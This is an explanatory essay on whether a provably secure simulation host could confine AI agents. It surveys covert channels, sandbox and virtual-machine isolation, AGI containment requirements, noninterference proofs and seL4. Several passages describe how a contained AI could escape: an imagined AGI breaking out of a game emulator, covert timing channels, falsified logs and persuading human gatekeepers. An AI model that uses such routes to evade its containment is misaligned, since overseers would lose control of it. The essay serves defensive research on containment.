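# The unhackable simulation host as a safety assumption for AI agents

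## What the claim says and the sandboxing it relies on

An unhackable simulation host is a computer that runs a simulated world in which an AI system acts, and that gives the AI no way to affect or signal to anything outside except by a route its designers intended. Some proposals for testing or using a powerful AI assume that such a computer exists or that engineers could build one. Their supporters reason that an AI which can act only inside a simulation can harm nobody outside it, however capable or hostile it is. The assumption concerns computer security, where researchers have worked since the early 1970s on running untrusted programs safely.

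### The agent, its world and the host

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions and receives observations. Each action changes something in the agent's surroundings, and the next observation reflects the change. For a warehouse robot, the surroundings are shelves and floors, and physics determines what each action does. In a simulation, a program determines this instead. It receives each action as a few numbers, updates the data that represent the world, and computes the agent's next observation from the updated data.

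Running an agent in a simulated world lets experimenters stop that world, copy it, rerun it from the same state and choose what it contains. But programs have bugs, which an agent can learn and use like any other regularity in its environment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, illustrate this with an imagined AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks) whose only objective is a high score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found ways to make the game execute code of their own choosing, which lets them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in its four-byte field. The AGI would look for the same trick. If the software that reports the score converts it to a wider number format, the AGI could score even higher by breaking out of the emulated console into the computer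 that runs the emulator. In this scenario, the AGI ends up running code on a server while still pursuing only a high score.

"Unhackable" has to mean that no action available to the agent, whether or not it is a deliberate attack, can change or signal to anything outside the simulation except through the designed channel. That channel is the route the builders intend for inputs and results. The host here is the whole computer that runs the simulation and the agent, including the hardware.

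### Four premises

An unhackable host does not by itself make the agent harmless. The full argument needs four premises:

1. The host confines the agent to the designed channel.
2. What passes through that channel is harmless.
3. The actual machine matches the specified host, both in how people built it and in how they operate it.
4. Nobody opens it: no person gives the agent another way out, whether on purpose, by mistake or under persuasion.

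Unhackability is only the first of the four premises. If all four hold, the agent can affect the outside only through the designed channel, and any effect it has that way is harmless.

The second premise matters more in some proposals than in others. In one version, simulated people earn food by factoring large numbers, and at the end the machine erases everything except a factorisation that a short program has checked. Very little can go wrong with releasing a list of prime numbers. Other versions would release software, scientific theories or conversation, and the host's security does not show that those are safe to use. The extreme case is the philosopher David Chalmers's "leakproof" simulation, which lets no information out.

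The third premise concerns how far the actual machine, with its configuration errors and imperfect chips, departs from its design. The fourth concerns staff. Babcock and colleagues cite role-playing games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, speaking as an AI, persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to release him, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. These informal games can't be used to estimate how often real operators would give in, but they do show that a person can defeat the sandbox without any fault in the computer.

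### Where the agent itself runs

An agent can be "in" a simulation in two senses. In most game-playing and robotics research, only the agent's body is inside the simulation. The simulator holds a character or a vehicle, and the neural network that steers it runs as a separate program on the same machine. A designer could also put the agent's thinking inside the simulated world. Its computations would then be events in that world, as the firing of neurons is an event in ours, and the simulator would calculate them along with everything else.

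Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, discuss this second arrangement as a way to keep an agent ignorant of the outside. All of the agent's computations would take place inside the virtual world, and a theorem would guarantee that even a full description of that world is not enough to deduce anything significant about the outside. They count this among the strongest forms of containment but add that the guarantee may be impossible to obtain.

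The choice also affects the first premise. An agent that runs beside the simulator interacts with the host through the actions it sends and through its own operation, which depends on machine-learning libraries, drivers and a graphics processor. Babcock and colleagues describe an AGI made of two components that pass input to each other, one of which mishandles memory. Such a system could exploit its own flaw and "execute code by thinking certain thoughts". Running the agent's thinking inside the simulated world closes that route, because the simulator interprets every step. Flaws in the simulator and physical side effects of running it remain. The agent would also probably be much slower, since a network that has to run on simulated physics can't use fast hardware directly.

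Many commercial agents follow a third pattern, in which the model runs on separate computers from the agent's tools. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a containment system of this kind. Its sandbox (a mechanism that limits what a running program can read, change or contact) holds the agent's tools and a client program that can call a language model over the network. Such a sandbox restricts what the model does with its tools. The servers that run the model are also part of the host, in the sense used here, and need their own security.

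What kind of action the agent can take matters at least as much as where it runs. The classic ranking is in Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force. An appendix by C. Weissman sets out eight levels of control that a user may have over a computer:

1. watching a display
2. starting programs from a fixed list
3. entering data and reacting to the response
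4. writing code that an interpreter executes
5. writing code that a compiler turns into machine instructions
6. writing machine code with ordinary rights
7. writing machine code with the operating system's own rights
8. altering the hardware

An agent that moves a simulated body is at level three. It can send only moves the simulator defines, and the simulator can check each one. An agent with a command line is at level five or six. It can write its own programs, run them directly on the processor, use any operating system service available to an ordinary program, and automate the search for weak points.

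Level three is safer, but it is hard to say by how much. Anderson warns that removing programming tools reduces the threat without eliminating it, since a user can still probe with out-of-sequence commands, nonsense values and badly timed interruptions. The Mario players did this, and got from level three to running machine code on the console using only button presses. Even a narrow channel can carry a lot of data over a long run. A controller with twelve buttons, read sixty times a second, can deliver up to 2.6 million bits in an hour, about 320 kilobytes, which is enough for a substantial program. The security of a simulated body therefore depends on the complexity of the code that handles its moves. That code has far more possible paths in a rich physical world with thousands of kinds of object than in a board game.

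### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) was the first careful statement of what it takes to keep a running program from communicating. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The service may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to its owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of it. The confinement problem is to constrain the service so that it can transmit information only to its caller. In a simulation, the agent is the service, the experimenters are the customer, and the owner is any person or device outside that could pick up a signal.

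Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a message or a file left where the owner can find it. Others use features that people don't usually think of as communication. Many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another has it open for reading. A confined program that may only read can open a file to mean "one" and close it to mean "zero", and an accomplice can read the bit by trying to write to that file. With two more files as clocks, they can transmit a stream of bits. The bill for the service can also carry a few bits. The program can also signal by alternating between calculating and using the disk, which another program can detect from changes in the system's speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that suitable coding will get a message through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

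He sorts the leaks into storage that outsiders can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Current usage is close to his. A side channel is any leak through a physical or timing effect that the designers did not intend as communication, and a covert channel is a side channel that a sender inside the sandbox uses on purpose.

Lampson's first remedy is to require that a program keep no memory between runs and never call another program. This is sufficient to confine it, but no practical program can avoid calling the operating system, if only implicitly when it takes its turn on the processor. So he relaxes the rule to let a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The operating system, which he calls the supervisor, cannot be confined, and confinement therefore depends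 on whether it is trustworthy. A trustworthy supervisor has to block storage leaks one by one. For the other two kinds of leak, Lampson proposes masking, in which the caller decides what goes into each channel and the supervisor enforces the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Experimenters could mask a simulation by fixing in advance how long it runs, how much of the machine it uses and how long its output is. If that takes too many resources, they can settle for an upper limit on how many bits per second might leak.

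Two of his conditions are hard to apply to AI. Requiring a program to keep no memory between calls means wiping the agent after every run, which conflicts with any experiment on an agent that learns over many runs. He also concedes that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The first premise says that *no* action gets out except through the designed channel. A list of blocked channels, however long, cannot establish that, because the premise also covers channels missing from the list.

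### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, but the Anderson panel found that virtually no existing system offered any protection against a user who set out to break its controls. A year later, Lampson took it as settled that systems could already stop a program from reading or altering what it should not. The panel blamed the structure of operating systems, because nearly all of their code ran with unrestricted access to the machine's memory and a mistake anywhere in it could hand control to an attacker. Systems had grown past 100,000 instructions, and the panel judged it virtually impossible to check a design of that size.

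It recommended moving the security decisions into one small mechanism, the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device with a record of what that program may do. Anderson makes three demands on it:

- The system must always invoke it, for the operating system's own accesses as well as the user's.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

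Designs for AI agents still fail to meet the second demand. Agents commonly run under a supervisor program that enforces the rules on file and network access and keeps the log. Abdollahi and colleagues observe that when the supervisor sits in the same virtual machine as the agent, an agent that takes over the machine can also take over the rules and the log.

The third demand leads to two terms used in every later argument about isolation. The trusted computing base is all the components whose failure would break the isolation. They are called "trusted" because the isolation depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. The attack surface is the parts of the host that the agent's actions can reach. A designer can shrink either one without changing the other. For example, removing an unused driver shrinks the base. Forbidding the agent to call a driver shrinks the surface, but the driver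 stays in the base because a flaw elsewhere might still let the agent reach it.

Even a perfect reference monitor does not solve Lampson's problem, because it only blocks forbidden accesses, and a program can signal without making one by keeping the processor busy. The first premise therefore needs protection against both forbidden accesses and this kind of signaling.

### The ladder of isolation

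Engineers can separate a program from the computer it runs on in several ways, which are naturally ordered by how much the two still share. Much of the difference lies in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full access to the hardware. Programs request services from it through system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the isolation system Amazon built for its cloud and gives code sizes for several such systems. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measures how much of the host's kernel some of them use. The sizes below are from 2020 and serve only as orders of magnitude.

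| Rung | Shared with the host | What must have no exploitable flaw | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Hardware, kernel, permitted files | The host kernel, including the code that applies the restrictions | About 806,000 lines in the Linux kernel that Anjali and colleagues measured |
| Container | Hardware and kernel, behind a private view of files, processes and network | The same kernel, and the software that sets up the container | As above |
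| Virtual machine | Hardware and a full set of emulated devices | The hypervisor, the program that emulates the devices, the host kernel beneath them | Over 1.4 million lines for the emulator QEMU and 120,000 for the hypervisor KVM, according to Agache and colleagues |
| Minimal virtual machine | Hardware and a few emulated devices | The same kinds of component, with a much smaller emulator | About 50,000 lines for Firecracker, plus KVM and the host kernel |
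| Separate machine | A network link, power, a building | Firmware, network equipment, every program that answers over the link | Depends on what answers |
| Air gap | Power, a building, the airwaves, people who carry data | Hardware, firmware, the procedures for carrying data | No line count applies |

A process sandbox uses operating system features to take rights away from an ordinary program. People choose it because it is quick. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one for AI agents whose jobs may be a 50-millisecond Python call, for which the overhead of a container or virtual machine can be excessive. But the entire kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

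Containers give each program what looks like a private computer, but they share one kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Docker, the best-known container system, blocked 44 of about 350 Linux system calls by default when Anjali and colleagues examined it. An operator can block more, at the risk of breaking programs. Agache and colleagues note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. A simulator is easier to restrict because it is one known program, and its operators could permit only the few calls it uses, whereas an agent with a general command line needs most of them open.

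Google's gVisor is a sandbox partway between a container and a virtual machine. It intercepts a program's system calls and handles most of them in a substitute kernel with few privileges. That kernel is allowed to make only 53 kinds of system call to the host's real kernel, or 68 if it uses the host's networking.

In a virtual machine, the agent gets its own complete operating system, and the designers assume that it may take control of that system. The barrier is now the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart with help from the processor. Ordinary virtual machines are weakest in the large amount of code that imitates disks, network cards and obsolete hardware. Firecracker leaves out most of that code, and its 50,000 lines are allowed to make only 36 kinds of system call to the host. *SideKernel* (2026) argues for holding coding agents in minimal virtual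 machines because an attacker then has to get through this small emulator, or the hypervisor, to reach the host. It correctly calls this argument architectural, since it rests on counting the barriers between the attacker and the host. *SideKernel* leaves open how minimal virtual machines compare with the stricter kinds of process sandbox, because the answer depends on which attacker one has in mind.

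Anjali and colleagues ran four workloads (calculation, networking, memory use and file writing) for ten minutes each and recorded which lines of the host's Linux kernel ran. Programs with no isolation exercised 63,163 lines, compared with 77,392 under Firecracker, 90,595 in ordinary containers and 91,161 under gVisor. Isolation restricts a program's access to the host but also causes more of the host's kernel code to run. The results show that the host kernel remains a working part of the barrier. They do not show that Firecracker is weaker than no sandbox, because an agent cannot steer the code that runs on its behalf. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux gave Firecracker a larger trusted computing base.

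The 1972 panel thought 100,000 instructions were too many to check. KVM alone has more lines of source code than that, and every level of sandboxing up to the minimal virtual machine runs on the Linux kernel. By the panel's standard, none of them meets the third requirement for a reference monitor, that it be small enough to check. Tools for checking code have improved greatly since then, and the leading attempt to fully meet that requirement is the seL4 microkernel, a very small kernel with a machine-checked proof.

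Some processors can enforce a barrier without relying on the host's operating system or hypervisor. Airlock uses this feature to run the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Abdollahi and colleagues list everything they trust: the hardware, the firmware, and the supervisor's virtual machine with its kernel, rule-checking software, device programs and audit service. That list still includes a Linux kernel, but the attack surface is different because the agent's file and network requests reach the kernel only through two narrow devices, each under the supervisor's rules. The system also copies its log to an external ledger that accepts new entries and never alters old ones. Airlock is still a prototype on emulated hardware because no commercial processor with the required Arm feature was available. Data moved between the two virtual machines at a rate 51 to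 70 per cent lower than within a single one.

Using a physically separate computer removes the shared processor and memory, but a link remains, and the software at the other end has to handle whatever arrives over it. The idea of a single separate machine is also too simple for a large AI system. Babcock and colleagues expected advanced systems to run on clusters, where every computer would hold both a process of the untrusted agent and a privileged program to police it. They doubted that existing sandboxes would suit this arrangement without considerable adaptation.

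The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, where the computer has no network connection to the outside. People may still make unplanned connections to get around a technical problem, and information can leak by radio, since a computer emits faint signals that vary with what it computes. Shielding against these signals exists, mostly for military use. Babcock and colleagues raised the more basic objection that an air gap does not protect the experiment itself, because an agent behind one could still falsify the test results or alter the hardware so that part of it survives into the next run.

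### What an AGI container would have to do

That objection explains the shape of the list that Babcock and colleagues drew up in 2016. They asked what a container would need if researchers were to run tests in it safely, and believe the results, on an AGI they did not understand and that might be much more intelligent than they had expected. They arrived at six requirements:

- It prevents unintended input and output, including radio interference, deleted files left on a disk and anything stored between tests.
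- It protects logs and debugging information, so that researchers see the computation that took place and not what the AGI would like them to see.
- It supports reliable checks, among them tripwires that shut the system down and that the AGI can neither remove nor study in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible, with all randomness coming from a known starting number.
- It allows a secure reset of the hardware to a clean state, which means that the AGI never gets the kind of access that would let it rewrite firmware.
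- It keeps simultaneous tests from communicating with one another.

The first and last of these are examples of Lampson's problem. Most of the others go beyond it and concern the second premise. People read a log and act on it, so it is part of the designed channel, and an agent that controls the log can do harm without escaping the host.

No software available at the time met all six. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues still thought a secure container was feasible. It would combine overlapping layers of existing techniques with a few new components, and alarms would catch an agent that had broken through one layer before it reached the next. In their 2017 guidelines they were less hopeful about the individual components. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the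 previous two years. From the rate of discovery they inferred that many more remained, and they saw no reason to think that any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human attacker. The evidence supports the first inference better than the second. The steady rate of discovery shows that there were still flaws to find in these products, but not that a much smaller host built for the purpose would have as many.

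The other obstacle was the burden that containment places on developers. The guidelines divide containment into light measures, which are simple and convenient; medium measures, which add a modest burden to development; and heavy measures, which might limit the AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Virtual machines and sandboxes count as light. Babcock and colleagues thought that only heavy containment was worth trusting against a superintelligence, but that developers in a race would not adopt it.

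Besides the difficulty of adapting sandboxes to clusters, the other major technical problem in the guidelines is the graphics processor, on which most large neural networks run. Its drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware, so they enlarge both the attack surface and the trusted computing base. Firecracker is small partly because it omits support for graphics processors. A host like Firecracker can run a simulated world, but the network that acts in that world has to run on another machine with a larger trusted computing base.

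Nine years later, responding to reports of agents escaping containers and virtual machines, Abdollahi and colleagues directly address two of the six requirements, preventing unintended channels and protecting the integrity of logs. They do not claim to remove every covert channel. Their stated assumptions and exclusions closely match three other premises. Airlock does not protect against misuse of the remote services its rules allow, physical attack, or hardware that fails to behave as specified, and it relies on the user to choose the right rules.

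## The case that a host can be proved secure

Testing cannot show that a host is unhackable, because testers try only some of the possible inputs. An attacker looks for the ones they missed, and a more capable attacker will probably find more of them. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. If its premises are true, no input lets an agent break out, so a superintelligent agent has no better chance than one that acts at random.

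Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, give the best-known statement of this view in AI safety in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs, because even the most intelligent system cannot "do what is provably impossible". Proofs can be very hard to find, but a simple program on cheap, reliable hardware can check them. An AI could therefore write software and a proof that the software is safe, and people could use the software without trusting the AI.

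Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a given specification when run. The hardware would run only software with such a proof. They write that the hardware's guarantees would be like laws of physics for the software. Even if our universe were a computer simulation, they argue, faster-than-light travel would still be provably impossible inside it. By the same reasoning, an agent could not escape from a simulation that had been proved secure.

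The programme covers much more than simulation hosts, including graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines. It has four steps: discover the necessary algorithms, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and they consider coding and proving the hard steps. A host should be one of the easier targets, because its specification can be very short. They similarly find it quite easy to specify, for ordinary computer security, that nobody gains access without valid credentials. A suitable specification for confinement has existed since 1982.

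### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference that year. It is the property that what one party does makes no difference to what another party can observe. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition for a machine that starts in a state s₀. Each action moves the machine to a new state and returns an output to whoever performed it. Suppose there are only two parties, the agent and an outside observer. Let α be any sequence of actions by either of them, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with all of the agent's actions deleted. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action *a* that the observer might perform next,

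output(run(s₀, α), *a*) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), *a*)

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after the sequence α. The left side is what the observer sees after all of α, and the right side is what the observer would have seen if the agent had done nothing. The two must be equal for every sequence, including attacks that no human would think of, and the equation contains no term for the agent's goals or intelligence.

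The requirement runs in one direction. Experimenters may still influence the agent, for example by choosing the starting conditions of its world.

Earlier definitions of security described a mechanism, such as a check on every access to a file. Rushby points out that people could easily build obviously insecure systems that satisfied the letter of such a definition. Noninterference concerns what an observer can find out, whatever the mechanism, so it also rules out some of Lampson's covert channels. When his confined program signals by opening a file, an accomplice's attempt to write to that file fails, but it would have succeeded if the program had done nothing. The two outputs differ, so the system fails the test. But the equation compares only the outputs that the model includes. If the model leaves out time, the system can pass even when a program can signal through delays.

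In this form, noninterference lets no results out, which suits only Chalmers's leakproof simulation. A machine that releases checked factorisations needs a weaker rule that lets the agent influence the outside only through the checker. Rushby calls such rules channel-control policies. His standard example is an encryption device in which readable messages enter on one side and can reach the network only through two components. One encrypts the body of the message, and the other passes on the address. To express this rule, the purge has to keep an action by the sending side if one of the two components acts after it, and delete it otherwise. Rushby notes that specifying what those components must do is a separate problem. For a simulation, that problem is to establish the second premise, that whatever passes through the designed channel is harmless.

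Channel control also shows how easily experts make mistakes in this area. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at it was incorrect, as they later recognised. J. Haigh and W. Young found a satisfactory definition, but Rushby argues that their theorem for verifying it was wrong. Because of this history, he had a computer check his own version.

The equation covers infinitely many sequences, so nobody can verify it case by case. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" reduces the task to three conditions on single steps. The verifier first decides which states of the machine look alike to the observer, and then shows that:

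1. in two states that look alike, any action by the observer returns the same output;
2. if two states look alike and the same action happens in both, the resulting states look alike;
3. an action by the agent always leads to a state that looks like the one before it.

The proof compares two runs that start from the same state, one with the agent's actions and one without. Both runs take each of the observer's actions, and condition 2 ensures that their states still look alike afterward. Only the first run takes the agent's actions, and condition 3 ensures that the states still look alike after those too. The runs therefore end in states that look alike, however long the sequence, and by condition 1 the observer gets the same output from both.

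### A worked example: the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life is a very simple simulated world made of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead, and all cells update together at each time step. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Given enough room, patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so an agent could in principle exist as a pattern, and its thinking would take place inside the world.

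Take a fixed grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with the left edge joined to the right and the top to the bottom so that every cell has eight neighbours. The computer's memory holds two copies of the grid, an old one and a new one, with the number 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. At each time step the program goes through the cells row by row and does the following for each:

1. It adds up the eight neighbours in the old copy, which gives a total *n*.
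2. It computes [*n* = 3] + *c* × [*n* = 2], where *c* is the cell's old value and a bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false.
3. It writes the result at the same position in the new copy.

The two copies then swap roles. The program stops after a number of steps that the experimenters chose in advance.

The program's working area consists of the two copies, the counters that track its position, and the running total. The claim is that, for every starting pattern and after any number of time steps:

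- (a) all memory outside the working area is unchanged;
- (b) every cell in the current copy is 0 or 1;
- (c) the computer has carried out the same instructions on the same memory addresses, in the same order, as it would have for any other pattern.

The proof is by induction. Before the first step the program has done nothing, so (a) and (c) hold, and (b) holds because the experimenters loaded only zeros and ones.

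Suppose all three hold after *t* steps. During the next step, the program computes each address from its row and column counters. These run from 0 to 999, and a neighbour's position wraps around at the edges, so every address it reads or writes lies within the working area, and (a) holds. By (b), all eight neighbours are 0 or 1, so *n* is between 0 and 8 and the formula gives 0 or 1. Therefore (b) holds for the new copy. The cells' contents never determine an address or the next instruction, so (c) holds. All three therefore hold after *t* + 1 steps, and so after any number of steps.

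The grid has 2^1,000,000 possible starting patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. The induction covers all of them, while testing could never cover more than a negligible fraction.

Part (c) deals with time. If each instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it handles, every pattern takes the same time to run. Many faster programs for the Game of Life skip empty regions, so a pattern could signal by dying out and making the computer finish early, much as Lampson's confined program signals by alternating between calculation and disk use. Even looking up the rule in a table would complicate the proof, because the contents of the cells would select an address. The verifier would have to show that this address always lies inside the table and that all entries take equally long to read.

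To connect this with noninterference, let the agent's actions be its choices of which cells start alive, and let the observer see the clock and all memory outside the working area. Two states look alike if they agree on these and the program has reached the same point in both. Choosing a cell changes only the grid, and by the induction, running the program keeps the two states looking alike. All three conditions therefore hold, and the observer sees the same thing whether the grid contains a superintelligence or is empty.

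The proof takes several things for granted:

- The compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions, does so faithfully and adds no shortcut that depends on the cells.
- The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe, and instructions take a constant time.
- No other program or device writes to the working area or to the program's own instructions.
- The program that loads the simulation sets aside the right amount of memory, separate from everything else.
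- The observer has no other source of information, such as the computer's power use, heat or radio emissions.
- The reasoning contains no mistake.

The agent's intelligence matters only if one of these assumptions is false, because a clever agent is more likely to find the error and use it. The proof also doesn't cover what happens when a person looks at the finished grid.

### The objection from undecidability

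Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) that containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can compute. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

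Suppose a procedure could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. For any program T, we could build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so by applying the procedure to it, we could tell whether T stops. No procedure can make this possible for every T, so no such procedure for detecting harm can exist.

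The proof is correct, but it concerns a different task. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Such a strategy depends on predicting what the agent will do, but an unhackable host doesn't, because it confines harmless and dangerous agents in the same way.

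In the Game of Life on an unlimited grid, no general method can predict whether a pattern will eventually die out, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Even on the small grid above, there may be no known practical way to predict it. The induction doesn't depend on that prediction, because the program writes only to its working area whatever the pattern does. Undecidability limits methods that must give the right answer about every program, but the confinement proof is only about the simulator, which its designers can choose because it is easy to reason about.

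The undecidability argument also depends on confinement. It works only if the first stage of the new program, running T, is harmless, so that any harm comes from the second stage. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's proof, is isolated from the external world. An unhackable host is an attempt to build a physical computer with the same isolation.

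They anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification (a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification) works for restricted kinds of program and input, such as train scheduling. But they think it cannot help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a language able to express any computation, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. People would want a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which it could not do under those restrictions.

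The language restrictions do not matter for a host, because they apply to the simulator and the agent can run any computation that fits inside it. The point about inputs and usefulness is much stronger, since an agent that knows nothing about our world is unlikely to stop an epidemic here. A short program can check the output if the designed channel releases only factorisations. But if the channel releases software for use in the world, somebody has to decide whether that software is harmful, and the theorem applies to that decision.

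Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof with any released software and refuse anything without one. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. A gatekeeper that requires proof will reject many harmless programs because nobody has managed to prove them harmless.

### The seL4 microkernel

A Life simulator needs only a few dozen lines of code, but a useful host needs an operating system. The most thorough proofs about an operating system are for seL4, a microkernel. Only the most basic functions, such as passing messages and assigning memory, run with full access to the hardware. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs, separated from one another. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) gives the kernel's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines, compared with tens of millions for mainstream operating systems.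 Heiser works at UNSW Sydney, where the group that created the kernel is now based.

Its developers proved three main properties:

- Functional correctness means that the kernel's code, written in the language C, does what its specification describes and nothing more. This excludes whole classes of common error, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory.
- Integrity means that a program running on the kernel cannot change data without authorisation.
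- Confidentiality means that such a program cannot learn information without authorisation.

*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) dates these proofs to 2009, 2011 and 2013. The developers have also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code on some processors, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler.

For the first premise, integrity rules out changes to anything outside the simulation, and confidentiality rules out signals. Confidentiality normally protects a secret from a spy, but here the roles are reversed, because the agent's behaviour is the secret that the rest of the world must not learn.

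Integrity and confidentiality both depend on the system's configuration. As seL4's developers explain, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between separately scheduled compartments. For some configurations, a proved start-up program sets the access rights from a written description.

seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program the use of one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. Heiser describes systems in which untrusted components can communicate only with one trusted component, which may act as a firewall. An experimenter could use the same layout and put the simulator in one compartment and the checker in another, with the checker as the simulator's only contact. This is Rushby's channel control in practice. The simulator could then be ordinary, unproved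 software, even a complete Linux system in a virtual machine. An agent that took over that system would gain only the rights of its compartment. If the kernel and the checker are sound, therefore, nobody has to prove anything about a large simulator.

Heiser reports that the first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years and used 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of C, about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If that held at larger scales, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would need more than a thousand person-years. Dividing a system into modules can reduce the effort, but a minimal kernel has little internal structure to divide. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as an example of what people can achieve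 by "gargantuan effort" and expect AI to make such proofs routine.

The proved code has an excellent record. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in it since 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. This is their own account, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014. They also cite independent evidence about CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reports that testing CompCert with automatically generated programs for about six years of processor time revealed none of the bugs in its middle stages that were found in all the other compilers tested.

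seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the results hold:

| Area | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour |
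| Start-up | About 1,200 lines of code bring the kernel into a correct initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent or do not misbehave |
| Information channels, for confidentiality only | The model includes every channel that matters |

The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof-checking program handled this proof correctly. The developers consider errors in either very unlikely and advise anyone worried to look at the assumptions in the table instead.

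They acknowledge that the last assumption in the table is false. The confidentiality proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not differences in timing. This gap matters more for a simulation host than for most other uses, because a hostile agent could create timing differences on purpose, and many such differences originate in the hardware. Sison's *Verification and cross-domain communication update* reports progress on proving that seL4 can block timing channels, but that work is unfinished.

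The assumption about devices is a problem for AI in particular because AI relies on graphics processors, which read and write memory directly. Many computers have a component, the IOMMU, that limits which memory a device can reach, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the proved versions accounts for it. Without it, a graphics processor and the software that controls it become part of the trusted computing base.

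The proved properties vary by processor. In 2026 the developers completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, so all three properties now hold there, as they do on one 32-bit Arm platform and on 64-bit RISC-V. For 64-bit Intel-type processors, the developers list only functional correctness. All the proofs apply to a single processor core, though Heiser reports that work on a multi-core design is under way. A typical AI server has many cores and several graphics processors, so none of the proved configurations covers it.

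The developers are still fixing problems outside the proofs. The July release notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) describe a possible crash during cache operations on older Arm processors, where the proofs rely on assumptions about the hardware. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the security and other issues that the developers fixed.

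### A proved hypervisor in commercial use

Since 2023, the part of Tegmark and Omohundro's programme closest to a simulation host has come into commercial use in the cloud. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced that Amazon had proved the correctness of a small component that separates customers' virtual machines from one another and from the rest of the hypervisor. The component controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) reports that it now runs on all of Amazon's cloud machines with Graviton5 processors, and calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

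Amazon's engineers designed the component for verification from the start, and they cite seL4 as an inspiration. They proved that its operations match their specification, that actions on one virtual machine do not change another's private state, and that observers can learn about a virtual machine's state only through flows that the design permits. This last result is a form of noninterference, and the permitted flows are equivalent to the designed channel.

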